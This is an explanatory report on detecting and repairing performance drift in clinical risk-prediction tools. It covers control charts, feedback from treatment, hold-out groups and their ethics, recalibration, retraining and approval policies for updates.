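During development, developers can try to prevent later failures by choosing inputs and learning methods that should hold up as conditions change, or by building a model that keeps learning. Success would save the most effort later, but the methods are immature and no model will withstand every shift. For example, Kolla and colleagues tried to steady the VA score by leaving out the inputs that had shifted, but failed.

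In preemptive work, a team of clinicians, informaticians and IT staff watches for planned changes and prepares the tools for them. The team can reconnect an input before a software update removes the old data field, or adjust a tool for a new group of patients before staff start using it on them. This might well have helped with Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model, because the hospital itself decided to extend the model to more patients. The team needs to know which tools depend on which data, and watching for changes takes a lot of expert time. Even then, the team sometimes has to wait for data from the new setting before it can correct a tool.

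In responsive maintenance, monitoring software triggers an update or a review when it detects that a tool's performance has declined. This suits gradual changes that nobody announces, such as the VA's falling event rate, and lets data scientists concentrate on the tools that most need attention. However, the software may react to changes too small to matter, and it cannot redesign a tool without help from the tool's users.

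Reactive work begins when a user complains. Users may report a problem that nobody had thought to measure, such as a change in working routines that makes predictions arrive too late. The drawback is that busy clinicians must notice the problem first.

The advice to combine the four approaches is sensible because each catches failures that the others miss. But Davis and colleagues give no data on how many failures each one catches or what it costs. A small hospital that cannot afford all four should probably start with preemptive checks, because somebody in the organisation will know in advance about new test kits, new diagnosis codes and wider rollouts.

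### How a control chart works

Every tool's results vary from month to month by chance. A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that the figure would rarely cross by chance alone.

Suppose a tool predicts 40 events a month at a large hospital. By chance, the actual number will typically vary by about √40, or 6.3. The simplest control chart sets its limits at three times that distance from 40, at 21 and 59. If the true rate rises to 50 a month, an observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) of 1.25, most months will still fall inside the limits, and the chart will take nearly a year on average to raise an alarm.

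A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can detect small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive months. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trace it to a 1954 paper by Page and give the usual formula:

*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *X*ᵢ − *μ*₀ − *K*)

Here *X*ᵢ is this month's figure, *μ*₀ is the expected figure, and *K* is an allowance equal to half the smallest change worth detecting quickly. The running total *U* starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when *U* exceeds a limit *H*.

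In the example, the hospital wants to detect a rise from 40 to 50, so *K* is 5. It sets *H* at 15. Each month it subtracts 45 from the number of events and adds the result to the running total, which can never go below zero. Suppose the true rate rises in the third month.

| Month | Expected events | Actual events | Actual − expected − 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 43 | −2 | 0 |
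| 2 | 40 | 38 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 52 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 40 | 47 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 40 | 49 | 4 | 13 |
| 6 | 40 | 51 | 6 | 19 (alarm) |

No single month comes close to 59 events, but the total passes 15 in the sixth month. The total never falls below zero, so a run of good months cannot offset a later decline. In practice, the expected number of events is the sum of that month's predicted risks, so it changes with the patients.

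By a standard approximation, this chart would take about four months on average to detect a rise to 50. It would give a false alarm about once in 12 years, compared with about once in 40 years for the simple chart's upper limit, so it is faster partly because it allows more false alarms. The hospital would need a second chart, running in the other direction, to detect a fall in the event rate.

In their guide to quality improvement, Feng and colleagues recommend separate charts for a tool's inputs and for the link between inputs and outcome, because an alarm does not show what went wrong. They simulated a tool that predicts blood pressure and changed both the patients' starting pressure and this link after 30 patients. The alarm came five patients later. A real change would usually be harder to find, but the charts could at least help investigators decide whether to examine the patients,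 the data or the medicine.

### Detecting a loss of calibration

Like the O:E, a chart of monthly totals can miss errors that cancel out. Franck and colleagues' version of the CUSUM compares two explanations for each patient's outcome: that the predicted risk *p* was right, or that it was wrong in a specified way and the true risk was

*g* = *δp*^*γ* / (*δp*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)

The value of *δ* shifts all the risks up or down, and *δ* = 2 doubles every patient's odds of the event. The value of *γ* changes their spread, and a value below 1 represents a tool whose predictions are too extreme. If both equal 1, *g* is the same as *p*. After each patient, the chart adds a score *W* to its running total *S*:

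*W* = log(*g* / *p*) if the event occurs, or log((1 − *g*) / (1 − *p*)) if it does not

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *W*)

With *δ* = 2 and *γ* = 1, *g* is about 18% for patients with a predicted risk of 10%. Each event among these patients adds 0.60 to the total, and each patient without an event subtracts about 0.10. If the tool is right, one patient in ten has the event, and the nine subtractions outweigh the one addition. If the true risk is 18%, events are frequent enough that the total rises.

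To set the limit, a computer simulates thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the predicted risks are correct, and finds the level that the total would rarely exceed by chance. It repeats this for each new group of patients, so the limit adjusts to their risks.

In simulations with one case at a time, the chart gave a false alarm after 234 cases on average and detected a doubling of the odds after 37. Hospitals should expect slower detection, because the simulated risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a patient with a 4% risk provides only about a third as much information. A doubling of the odds is also a much bigger change than an O:E of 1.25. A false alarm every 234 patients would mean more than 40 a year at a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, though Franck and colleagues used a far stricter setting in their case study.

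That case study used pictures of animals and vehicles, so the method still needs to be tested on patients. The method requires only predictions and outcomes. A hospital could therefore use it on a proprietary tool without seeing the model, provided the vendor lets the hospital store the predictions.

Researchers at Vanderbilt instead use a detector that redraws a model's calibration curve as each new outcome arrives, triggers an update when performance declines and helps to choose which records to use for the update. Levy and colleagues explain that using records from a short period picks up changes quickly but may include too few patients, while using a longer period may lag behind. They used the latest 2,000 patients for their COVID-19 model. At a hospital with 10,000 patients and 400 events a year, this would cover about ten weeks and only 80 events.

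### How many events does it take?

Suppose a hospital compares the number of events with the number predicted. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real error (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. If *r* is the O:E it wants to detect, the number of expected events it needs is roughly:

*E* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (*r* − 1)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For an O:E of 1.25, *E* is 7.84 / 0.0625, or about 125.

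| O:E to detect | Expected events needed | Time at 40 events a year | Time at 800 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31 | 9 months | 2 weeks |
| 1.25 | 125 | 3 years | 2 months |
| 1.1 | 784 | 20 years | 1 year |

The smaller hospital could go three years without good evidence that a quarter more patients were having the event than the tool predicted. By then, the vendor may well have replaced the model. A better chart would help a little, but the hospital has too few events. Unless it pools its data with other hospitals, it will have to rely mainly on its staff and on checks of the tool's inputs.

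### Which alarms deserve a response?

If a hospital tests each of its 20 tools monthly, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect 12 false alarms a year. Each one takes time that staff could spend investigating a real fault. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce this number, but a faulty tool would then affect patients for longer before staff detected the fault.

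*KAISEN* (2026) added artificial drift to patient data and tried three alarm limits in 48 test runs. It recommends none of them as a default, because a limit that works in one population may give too many or too few alarms in another where the figures vary more. A hospital should decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, then set the limit using its own data from a period when the tool was working well.

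Even a true alarm may not matter, because with millions of patients the VA could detect differences far too small to affect anyone's care. Davis and colleagues (2022) describe how to define a clinically meaningful change as an open problem, but point out that errors near the threshold for action do the most harm. If staff act at a risk of 10%, a patient whose true risk is 12% but whose predicted risk is 8% will go without help. A patient whose true risk is 70% will still get help if the tool predicts 60%.

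One practical solution is to base the limit on how much work the hospital's staff can handle. If a programme has enough staff to review seven patients for each true case, its minimum PPV is about 14%, which the VA score had reached by December 2020. A hospital that worries more about missed cases can set a minimum sensitivity instead. Clinicians can debate either limit more easily than a statistical significance level, and they can do so before the tool goes live.

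Overall figures can also hide a failure in one group of patients. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023, monitored and updated its models for the whole population because that is current practice. *KAISEN* instead tracks the gap between commercially insured patients and those who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes.

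Such checks require a lot of data. If a group accounts for a tenth of the events, the larger hospital in the table needs 19 months to detect an O:E of 1.25 in that group, and the smaller one needs 31 years. Testing ten groups at the 5% level also gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In their 2023 readmission study, Feng and colleagues tried a different test, which looks for any group whose predicted risks are too extreme. Of the methods that allowed for the effects of treatment, it was consistently the best at detecting a decline. But its alarms are harder to interpret and may come from a very small group for whom the model was never well calibrated.

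### Why a successful tool can look broken

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of an event. Without treatment, 40 would have the event. Staff give all 100 a treatment that halves the risk, so only 20 have it. The tool's positive predictive value (PPV) drops from 40% to 20% because the treatment prevented 20 events.

Other measures get worse too. The O:E among flagged patients falls from 1 to 0.5. If another 60 events occur among unflagged patients, sensitivity falls from 40% (40 out of 100) to 25% (20 out of 80). A control chart would raise an alarm, and the tool would appear to be failing badly. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model's predictions describe patients whose care it has not influenced, so using it effectively can make those predictions wrong. The tool therefore appears to deteriorate faster when it and the treatment work better.

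Retraining can then harm patients. A model retrained on those records may estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If the threshold is 30%, the new version will not flag them, staff will not treat them, and 40 in every 100 will again have the event. Davis and colleagues call this "updating away useful signals".

Feedback can also make a bad tool look good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns of self-fulfilling prophecies. If a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment and the patient dies, the prediction will look correct in the records, even if the patient would have survived with treatment.

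A falling O:E can therefore mean that the tool is successful, that the model is outdated, or that care in general has improved. Measuring accuracy only in patients whom staff did not treat doesn't settle the matter, because these patients are not typical. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) points out that most of them had low predicted risks, and that ignoring the effect of treatment can increase false alarms. Its simulations also examined how excessive trust in a model can delay detection of a real decline. If doctors treat nearly everyone the tool flags, there are few untreated high-risk patients whose outcomes could reveal that the predictions are wrong.

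### Causal modelling

One remedy is to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. Suppose doctors arranged a follow-up appointment for 80% of a certain type of high-risk patient. Statisticians can use the other 20% to represent the whole group by counting each of them five times, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

The method depends on two conditions. First, the records must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors skipped the appointment for patients who looked well, and nobody wrote that down, the answer will be wrong and nobody will be able to tell from the data. Second, every type of patient must have some chance of going without the treatment. This is less likely when a tool is accurate, because doctors will follow it more consistently.

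In a 2023 study, Feng and colleagues simulated a readmission tool and compared seven monitoring procedures, six that accounted for the effect of treatment and a naive one that did not. They changed the patients' risk at a known moment in 12 settings. The naive procedure detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, partly because positive predictive value had already dropped when the tool went into use. In other settings, it was among the slowest. A hospital cannot know in advance which setting it is in, so it cannot rely on the naive procedure to detect a change quickly.

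They also tested whether it helps to assign treatment partly at random. This sped up detection when the change affected the outcomes of patients with a follow-up appointment, which doctors arranged less often, but slowed it when the change affected the outcomes of patients without one. In both cases, randomisation removes the need to guess why doctors treated some patients and not others.

With causal modelling, nobody has to go without a prediction. But it needs good records of what staff did, which most British healthcare settings lack, according to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024). It can also be impossible to determine how much a risk score contributed to a decision. A surgeon who sees a high score and decides not to operate might have made the same decision without it.

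### Withholding predictions from some patients

A more reliable method is to withhold predictions from staff for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out group. These patients get ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk without the tool's influence. If O:E stays near 1 in the hold-out group and falls among everyone else, the model is still sound and using it is preventing events. If O:E falls in both groups, the model is out of date. The hospital can also retrain the model on the hold-out records, so that it doesn't learn to rate high-risk patients as low-risk.

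*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) examines how large the group of patients treated without the tool should be. If the group is too small, the new model will be inaccurate and harm everybody who later relies on it, but if it is too large, more patients than necessary miss the tool's benefit. The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with a high score receive aspirin, which lowers the risk.

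In a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, the estimated best size for the hold-out group was about 10,000 of the 400,000 women. A second method gave about 13,000. Both estimates relied partly on synthetic data because the original records were not available. The best proportion to hold out gets smaller as the population grows, so the method suits national programmes much better than single hospitals.

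By the paper's figures, withholding the score from the group of about 10,000 women would lead to roughly 17 to 32 more cases of pre-eclampsia among them. This is a range because the paper gives two slightly different rates for care without the score. The group is 2.6% of the size of the group that receives the score, so withholding it prevents more cases than it causes if this preserves more than 2.6% of the score's benefit for the women who receive it. That seems a low threshold, since the score would otherwise go five years without an update or be retrained on misleading records.

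### Measuring whether the tool helps

A random hold-out group can also show whether the tool improves outcomes. If patients with predictions do better than patients without them, the hospital has measured the tool's efficacy as part of care, not just its accuracy. The result also depends on whether staff see the prediction, whether they act on it and whether the treatment works.

If a trial randomises individual patients, doctors who see predictions for half their patients may start to treat the other half differently, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Hospitals can avoid much of this by randomising whole wards or clinics. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the sites start without the tool and switch it on in random order. Chislett and colleagues mention such a trial in Welsh primary care, with a tool that predicts emergency admissions. This design is easier to accept because every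 site eventually gets the tool, and a hospital has to install new software in some order anyway. But the comparison ends once the last site has switched, so it can't show whether the tool still helps five years later.

These trials need a lot of patients. If a tool reduced deaths among patients with sepsis from 15% to 13.5%, researchers would need about 8,500 of these patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital with 400 cases a year would take more than 40 years to enrol that many, and randomising by ward would require even more patients. Only a large group of hospitals could measure such an effect. A single hospital could still measure an outcome that needs less time to study, such as the time to the first antibiotic, though faster antibiotics do not guarantee fewer deaths.

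### Is it ethical to withhold predictions?

The argument for hold-out groups is that the alternatives also harm patients. A hospital can leave a model unchanged as it becomes less accurate, update it on records distorted by its own success in preventing bad outcomes, or withhold its predictions from some patients, who form the hold-out group. Chislett and colleagues argue that each choice violates some ethical principle, so a violation alone is not enough reason to reject hold-out groups. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have one, because an inaccurate score can harm the whole population, while a hold-out group disadvantages a limited number of people. Those people can still receive every treatment, and their doctors can still judge their risk without the score.

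One argument against randomly withholding a tool's predictions is that doctors have a duty to each patient, so they should consult a useful score if one exists, as patients would reasonably expect. Randomised trials usually rest on equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which option is better, and that justification no longer applies once a tool has proved its worth. Withholding predictions in secret could also damage trust in the health service.

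Asking for consent is only a partial solution, because volunteers tend to differ from other patients and a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Random selection without consent avoids this bias but takes away the patient's choice. Randomising whole hospitals or regions ensures that patients in the same place receive the same care. However, the quality of care can then depend on where patients live, and a few hospitals may not represent the whole population.

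Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether it is ethical to have a hold-out group, for whom the score is withheld, depends on the tool. They think one could be justified for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency admission to hospital within a year. Family doctors can consult SPARRA, but its result is one consideration among many, and any harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow. They argue that a hold-out group for the Epic Sepsis Model would be a gross violation of research ethics, because a missed case can kill within hours and very ill inpatients cannot freely consent.

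Chislett and colleagues' verdict on sepsis assumes that the alerts help, which neither Wong and colleagues' study nor the figures from Ochsner established. While nobody knows whether a hospital's sepsis alerts save lives, switching them on ward by ward in random order is easier to defend than Chislett and colleagues' argument suggests. If such a trial showed that the alerts save lives, withholding them would be indefensible. Feedback from treatment would then also be strongest, and to judge whether the alerts still worked, the hospital would have to rely on careful records of what staff did and on causal modelling, with its assumptions.

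## What should be done with a tool that has deteriorated?

A hospital can respond in seven ways once it has confirmed that a tool has deteriorated. The table lists them from least to most drastic.

| Response | What changes | Evidence that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a data feed | The inputs | Values are missing, late or recorded in a new way |
| Move the threshold | Which patients staff act on | Ranking holds up, but there are too many or too few alerts |
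| Recalibrate | The predicted risks | Ranking holds up, but the risks are too high, too low or too extreme |
| Retrain | The model's weights | The links between inputs and outcome have changed, and there are enough recent events |
| Redesign | The inputs, the outcome or the intended patients | Retraining would reproduce the fault |
| Suspend | Whether staff see predictions for now | The predictions may be doing harm, and no repair is ready |
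| Retire | Whether anyone uses the tool again | No affordable repair would make it worth using |

Hospitals should usually try smaller updates first. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, gives the general rule that the size of an update should depend on the kind of decline, how bad it is and how much new data there is. A bigger change needs more data and more checking. It also discards more of what the developers learned from earlier patients, which is why Davis and colleagues objected in 2022 to routine retraining on recent cases.

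### Repairs that leave the model alone

A hospital should fix faults in a tool's input data at the source. When Clalit's new LDH test kit shifted the LDH values, only that input needed correcting. Recalibrating the model would have changed every patient's risk, and somebody would have had to reverse the change once the input was right again. Late data also need fixing at the source, because new weights would not have made laboratory results arrive any sooner in Kopanitsa's four systems.

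Moving the threshold suits a tool that still ranks patients well but gives staff too much or too little work. The VA could have regained some of its score's lost PPV by flagging fewer than a tenth of veterans, though it would then have missed more of those who went on to be admitted or die. The threshold is the simplest thing for a hospital to adjust in Epic's sepsis score, whose values are not probabilities.

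If clinicians chose the threshold on medical grounds, correcting the tool's risk estimates is better than moving the threshold. If treatment is worthwhile at a 10% risk and the tool has begun to overestimate, raising the threshold to 15% may select the right patients, but doctors and patients will still see risks that are too high.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's output risks to match current event rates without relearning the model. The usual formula is:

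logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the original prediction, *p*′ is the corrected one, and logit(*p*) is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the corrected prediction equals the original.

The intercept *a* raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk. Suppose a tool overestimates risk, and the right correction is to set *a* to −0.5 and leave *b* at 1. A predicted risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is −1.386. Subtracting 0.5 gives −1.886, which corresponds to a risk of about 13%. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.61.

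The slope *b* changes how far apart the predicted risks are. If they are too extreme, a value below 1 brings them closer together. The last column of the table uses 0.7, close to the slopes that Kopanitsa measured in the sepsis and intensive care systems after month six.

| Original risk | Corrected with *a* = −0.5, *b* = 1 | Corrected with *a* = 0, *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% | 18% |
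| 20% | 13% | 27% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 80% | 71% | 73% |

The risks are in the same order in every column, because recalibration preserves the ranking of patients as long as *b* is positive. The AUROC therefore stays the same, and recalibration cannot help a tool that has lost its ability to tell patients apart. It also would not have changed which veterans the VA flagged, because the VA flagged the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Recalibration does change who is flagged if the threshold is fixed at, say, 10%, where the −0.5 correction would remove the alerts for patients whose original risk was between 10% and 15.5%.

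Analysts estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a logistic regression to recent patients with known outcomes, with the logit of the original prediction as the only input. To estimate *a* alone, they fix *b* at 1. Feng, in *Updating risk prediction models*, a lecture at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), notes that this works with any kind of model because all it needs from the model is its predictions. A hospital could recalibrate a proprietary tool this way without seeing inside it, if the licence allowed.

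Estimating one number takes far fewer cases than estimating a whole model, but with too few cases the estimate is still imprecise. With 40 events, the margin of error on *a* is roughly 0.3. If the estimate is −0.5, the true value could be anywhere from −0.8 to −0.2, and the patient with an original risk of 20% could have a true risk anywhere from 10% to 17%.

Applying the same correction to all patients can also serve a small group badly. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, simulated a population in which one group made up a fifth of the patients. That group's calibration error (zero is perfect) was 0.59 after a common correction and 0.50 after one that took account of group, but the second correction raised the larger group's error from 0.18 to 0.23.

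### Finding the smallest sufficient update

If the links between inputs and outcome have changed, correcting the output is not enough. Developers can re-estimate a few weights, re-estimate all of them or add new inputs. The more numbers they re-estimate, the better the model will fit the recent patients, but some of the improvement will come from fitting chance patterns in that group. Developers can use two tests to look for the smallest update that is sufficient.

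The closed testing procedure, which Vergouwe and colleagues proposed, chooses among four options: keep the model, correct the intercept, correct the intercept and slope, or refit all the weights. As *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* explains, it starts by comparing the original model with the refitted one, using a likelihood ratio test:

*LR* = 2 × (log *L*(refitted) − log *L*(original))

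*L* is the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. The refitted model will always score at least as well on the patients used to fit it, so the difference has to be larger than chance would usually produce with that many re-estimated weights. If it isn't, the analyst keeps the original model. Otherwise the analyst compares the refitted model with the intercept correction, then with the intercept and slope correction, and chooses the first one that the refitted model does not significantly improve on. If it improves significantly on both, the analyst uses the refitted model. Stopping at the first non-significant difference keeps the overall chance of a needless update close to the chosen level, usually 5%.

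This test suits regression models. Davis, Greevy and colleagues developed one that also works for decision trees and neural networks (*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, 2019). Software draws many random samples from the recent patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once (the bootstrap). It fits each kind of update to each sample and measures the errors on the patients left out. The spread of the results indicates how much an update's apparent accuracy depends on which patients were sampled. The analyst then chooses the simplest update that is not significantly worse than an ideal one, such as a new model. In an example from Feng's lecture, correcting only the intercept is significantly worse than fitting a new model (*p* = 0.001), but correcting both the intercept and the slope is not (*p* = 0.06), so the analyst corrects both.

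In simulations, Davis and colleagues' test mostly made sensible choices. It generally selected no update when nothing had changed. When the patient mix changed, it selected either no update or a modest recalibration. It selected an intercept correction when the event rate changed, and a refit when the links between inputs and outcome changed. The selected updates calibrated the model at least as well as more complex ones. On VA hospital admissions, however, the test selected simpler updates than later performance justified when it had only small sets of recent patients. Differences between updates are rarely statistically significant in small samples, so the test tends to select the simplest option.

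Both tests assess statistical significance. Davis and colleagues (2022) point out that such tests do not establish whether a difference matters to patients, or whether the selected update makes the tool good enough to use.

### Retraining on too few cases

Retraining a model on a small number of recent cases can make it worse than leaving it unchanged. The clearest example comes from American lung transplants, where predicted survival one year after surgery helps decide who receives donor lungs. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, fitted a model to transplants from 2007 to 2009 and simulated five ways of maintaining it over the next six years. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths. The table compares updating every quarter with updating every two years, each time using only the data collected since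 the last update.

| Strategy | AUC, quarterly | Calibration slope, quarterly | AUC, two-yearly | Calibration slope, two-yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Correct the intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Correct intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.605 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.602 | 0.58 |
| Refit all weights | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.601 | 0.57 |

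None of these models ranked patients well, but refitting every quarter did worst. Each refit estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths, or four deaths per number. With so little data, a few deaths among patients with an unusual characteristic can give that characteristic a huge weight that does not hold for the next quarter's patients. The slope of 0.02 means that the predictions were far too extreme. Refitting on the latest eight quarters raised the AUC to 0.602 and the slope to 0.76, which was still no better than recalibration.

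Closed testing did not prevent the problem. It resulted in 12 updates over 24 quarters, including five refits. One bad refit may well have led to another, since each update started from the previous version and a badly fitted model is easy to outperform.

Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that more frequent updating works better, whichever method is used. Their figures support this for recalibration, but refitting worked better when it was less frequent. Quarterly refitting had the same average squared error as never updating, 0.118, compared with 0.113 for recalibration. The simulation also favoured frequent updates because it used each quarter's one-year outcomes to predict the next quarter, whereas a real transplant programme would have to wait a year for those outcomes.

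*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues, 2023) reports that the general advice for small samples is not to update. That advice is sound for retraining but seems too strict for an intercept correction, which did well here on 60 deaths. Retraining can make a model worse even with plenty of cases, because the records may reflect treatment that the tool prompted. In a simulation reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it correctly leaves unflagged, after one retraining.

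Retraining cannot fix some faults. The Bern intensive care model had partly learned that a patient without a recent laboratory test is safe, and it would learn this again from the same kind of records. Its developers would have to change how it handles old and missing results. Building an entirely new model is seldom the answer, though. Otokiti and colleagues cite more than 80 models for prognosis after a stroke and more than 100 after a brain injury, so many that clinicians are unsure which to use.

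### Continuously updated models

Jenkins and colleagues argue that a model revised only periodically is always out of date. Suppose an event becomes steadily more common over five years. A model fitted to data from those years will be calibrated to the middle of the period, so it will already be two and a half years behind when it goes into use. Somebody then has to notice that its predictions have become less accurate, find the money and produce a revision, while doctors go on using the inaccurate predictions. A continuously updated model would adjust as each outcome arrived.

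Nobody can validate every version of a continuously updated model, because a version may last for only one patient. Jenkins and colleagues suggest prequential testing, which has a long history in economic forecasting. The system makes each prediction before the outcome is known, scores it once the outcome arrives, and only then uses the outcome to update the model. The accumulated scores measure how well the whole process of predicting and updating works.

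In their 2021 paper, Feng and colleagues went further and proved a limit on how much harm the updating can do. Their method recalibrates a model continuously. It starts from a strong presumption that the original model is right, and each new outcome shifts the estimates of *a* and *b* slightly. They define the loss on each patient as −log of the probability that the tool gave to what happened. If the tool predicted a 20% risk, the loss is 1.61 if the event occurs and 0.22 if it does not. Over *T* patients, the cost of updating is:

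average extra loss = (1/*T*) × Σ (loss with updating − loss with the original model)

This average cannot exceed a margin that the developers choose in advance, no matter how the patients change. Feng and colleagues mostly set the margin at 5% of the original model's loss. The guarantee gets tighter as patients accumulate and looser as the number of adjustable weights grows, so it is useful for recalibration but of little use for refitting a large model.

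They tested the method on 108,002 admissions to UCSF's hospitals between 2012 and 2020, using a model that predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The diagnosis became less common over the period, and the updates gradually lowered the predictions. The calibration error fell from 1.53 to 0.69, or to 0.45 with a version that allowed for repeated shifts. As expected, the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.904 to about 0.907. It reached 0.925 when the system also blended in a second model, repeatedly refitted on all earlier admissions. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the original model was trained on only 92 cases and the refitted one eventually had many times more.

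The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, so the updated tool can do worse than the original for a while, especially early on. It does not protect a particular group of patients unless that group has its own updating procedure. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct.

Jenkins and colleagues list further objections to continuous updating. Nobody knows how quickly a model should reduce the weight it gives to data from earlier patients. Routine records, the only continuous source of data, have more gaps and errors than research data. Some tools, such as those used to compare hospitals, should not adapt at all. If a readmission model adjusted to a hospital's worsening results, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions would return to 1 and hide the decline. According to *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, few researchers have used methods for continuous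 updating in healthcare.

Continuously recalibrating one or two numbers is therefore much easier to defend than continuously retraining the whole model. Jenkins and colleagues also describe a compromise for conditions in which survival is improving. Developers estimate the weights from all available years, so that they have enough cases, but estimate the baseline risk from recent years only.

### Decline through repeated approvals

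Most updates will still go through some kind of approval, but a series of reasonable approvals can add up to a bad result. Approval tests usually allow a new version to be slightly worse in some respect, because it may be cheaper or need fewer inputs. If each version may be 0.01 worse than the last on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, ten approvals can take a tool from 0.85 to 0.75. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

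Feng, Emerson and Simon examined the danger in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers deploy changes under a plan agreed in advance. That idea later became the PCCP. They argue that the risk is greater for software than for drugs because software is easier to change. They also warn that makers have sometimes altered products only to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors.

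In one simulation, the maker kept proposing versions that were 0.025 worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 0.0125 better on the other, alternating which one got worse. The test allowed a margin of 0.05. When each version was compared only with the last approved one, about nine updates passed, and sensitivity and specificity both fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

Comparing every version with the original instead would have largely prevented this decline, but when the original is weak, this policy can approve updates that make the tool worse. In another simulation, the first model scored only about 0.70 on both measures, and the later proposals improved and then fluctuated. Almost any proposal could beat the original, so the policy approved more than 40 versions, including many that were worse than the one they replaced. The final version scored 0.75, compared with 0.80 under stricter policies.

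Feng and colleagues propose that a new version should have to pass a test against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, using only data collected after the new version was proposed. The maker would also have a limited budget for errors. Each test would use up part of it, which the maker would get back only after a set time or, under a variant of the policy, by proving a real improvement. Feng and colleagues also suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, because no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without blocking too many good updates.

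With these safeguards, sensitivity and specificity in the first simulation stayed at about 0.78. The safeguards also delayed improvements somewhat. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the period was about 0.755, compared with 0.771 under the looser policy.

The safeguards assume a stable population, which is a more serious weakness because drift is the main reason for updating a tool. When Feng and colleagues made the best model change frequently, the safeguarded policy ended with a specificity of 0.63, whereas keeping the first model would have given 0.77.

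Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addresses shifting populations by letting the system withhold predictions. The developers set a fixed penalty for each prediction withheld. If the population changes only a limited amount between checks, the system's average loss can exceed that penalty by only a small margin. In tests, the system withheld more predictions when performance kept dropping and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable. However, it withholds predictions from patients at random, which raises the same ethical questions as a hold-out group.

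### Training methods that resist drift

A model that deteriorated more slowly would need fewer updates, so there would be fewer to approve. Xiong and colleagues designed their suicide-risk method, ADAPT, to slow this deterioration. They fit a separate model to each year's data, including the current year's. They then consider mixtures of these models and keep those that still predict reasonably well for current patients, using them as a rough approximation of possible future conditions. The final model is the one that performs best in its worst case across those conditions.

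ADAPT lost 2.6% of its advantage over random ranking in two years at Mass General Brigham, while an ordinary model trained on all earlier records lost 5.1%. The result was nearly the same when the models were moved to Duke. ADAPT was also more accurate on patients from the training year, with an average AUC of 0.815 compared with 0.800 for the ordinary model. A more cautious method, designed for the worst possible mixture of past years, even an implausible one, lost the least over eight years, but its average AUC started at only 0.730.

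ADAPT assumes that the future will resemble some blend of the past, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a new pandemic would need other measures. They tested only how well it ranked patients by risk, so a hospital using ADAPT would still have to monitor calibration and the number of false alarms.

### Version records, rollback and notice to clinicians

Every repair creates a new version of the tool, even if it changes only the threshold. To know which version produced a given prediction, a hospital has to record the weights, the values of *a* and *b*, the threshold, how each input connects to the record system, and the dates of use. It also needs to record the test results that justified the change and who approved it.

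These records make it possible to roll back to an earlier version when an update goes wrong. Rollback is quick, but it does not restore the conditions in which that version was used. If the laboratory has since changed its test kit, the earlier version will need the new correction for that test's results. The decline in performance that prompted the update will also return.

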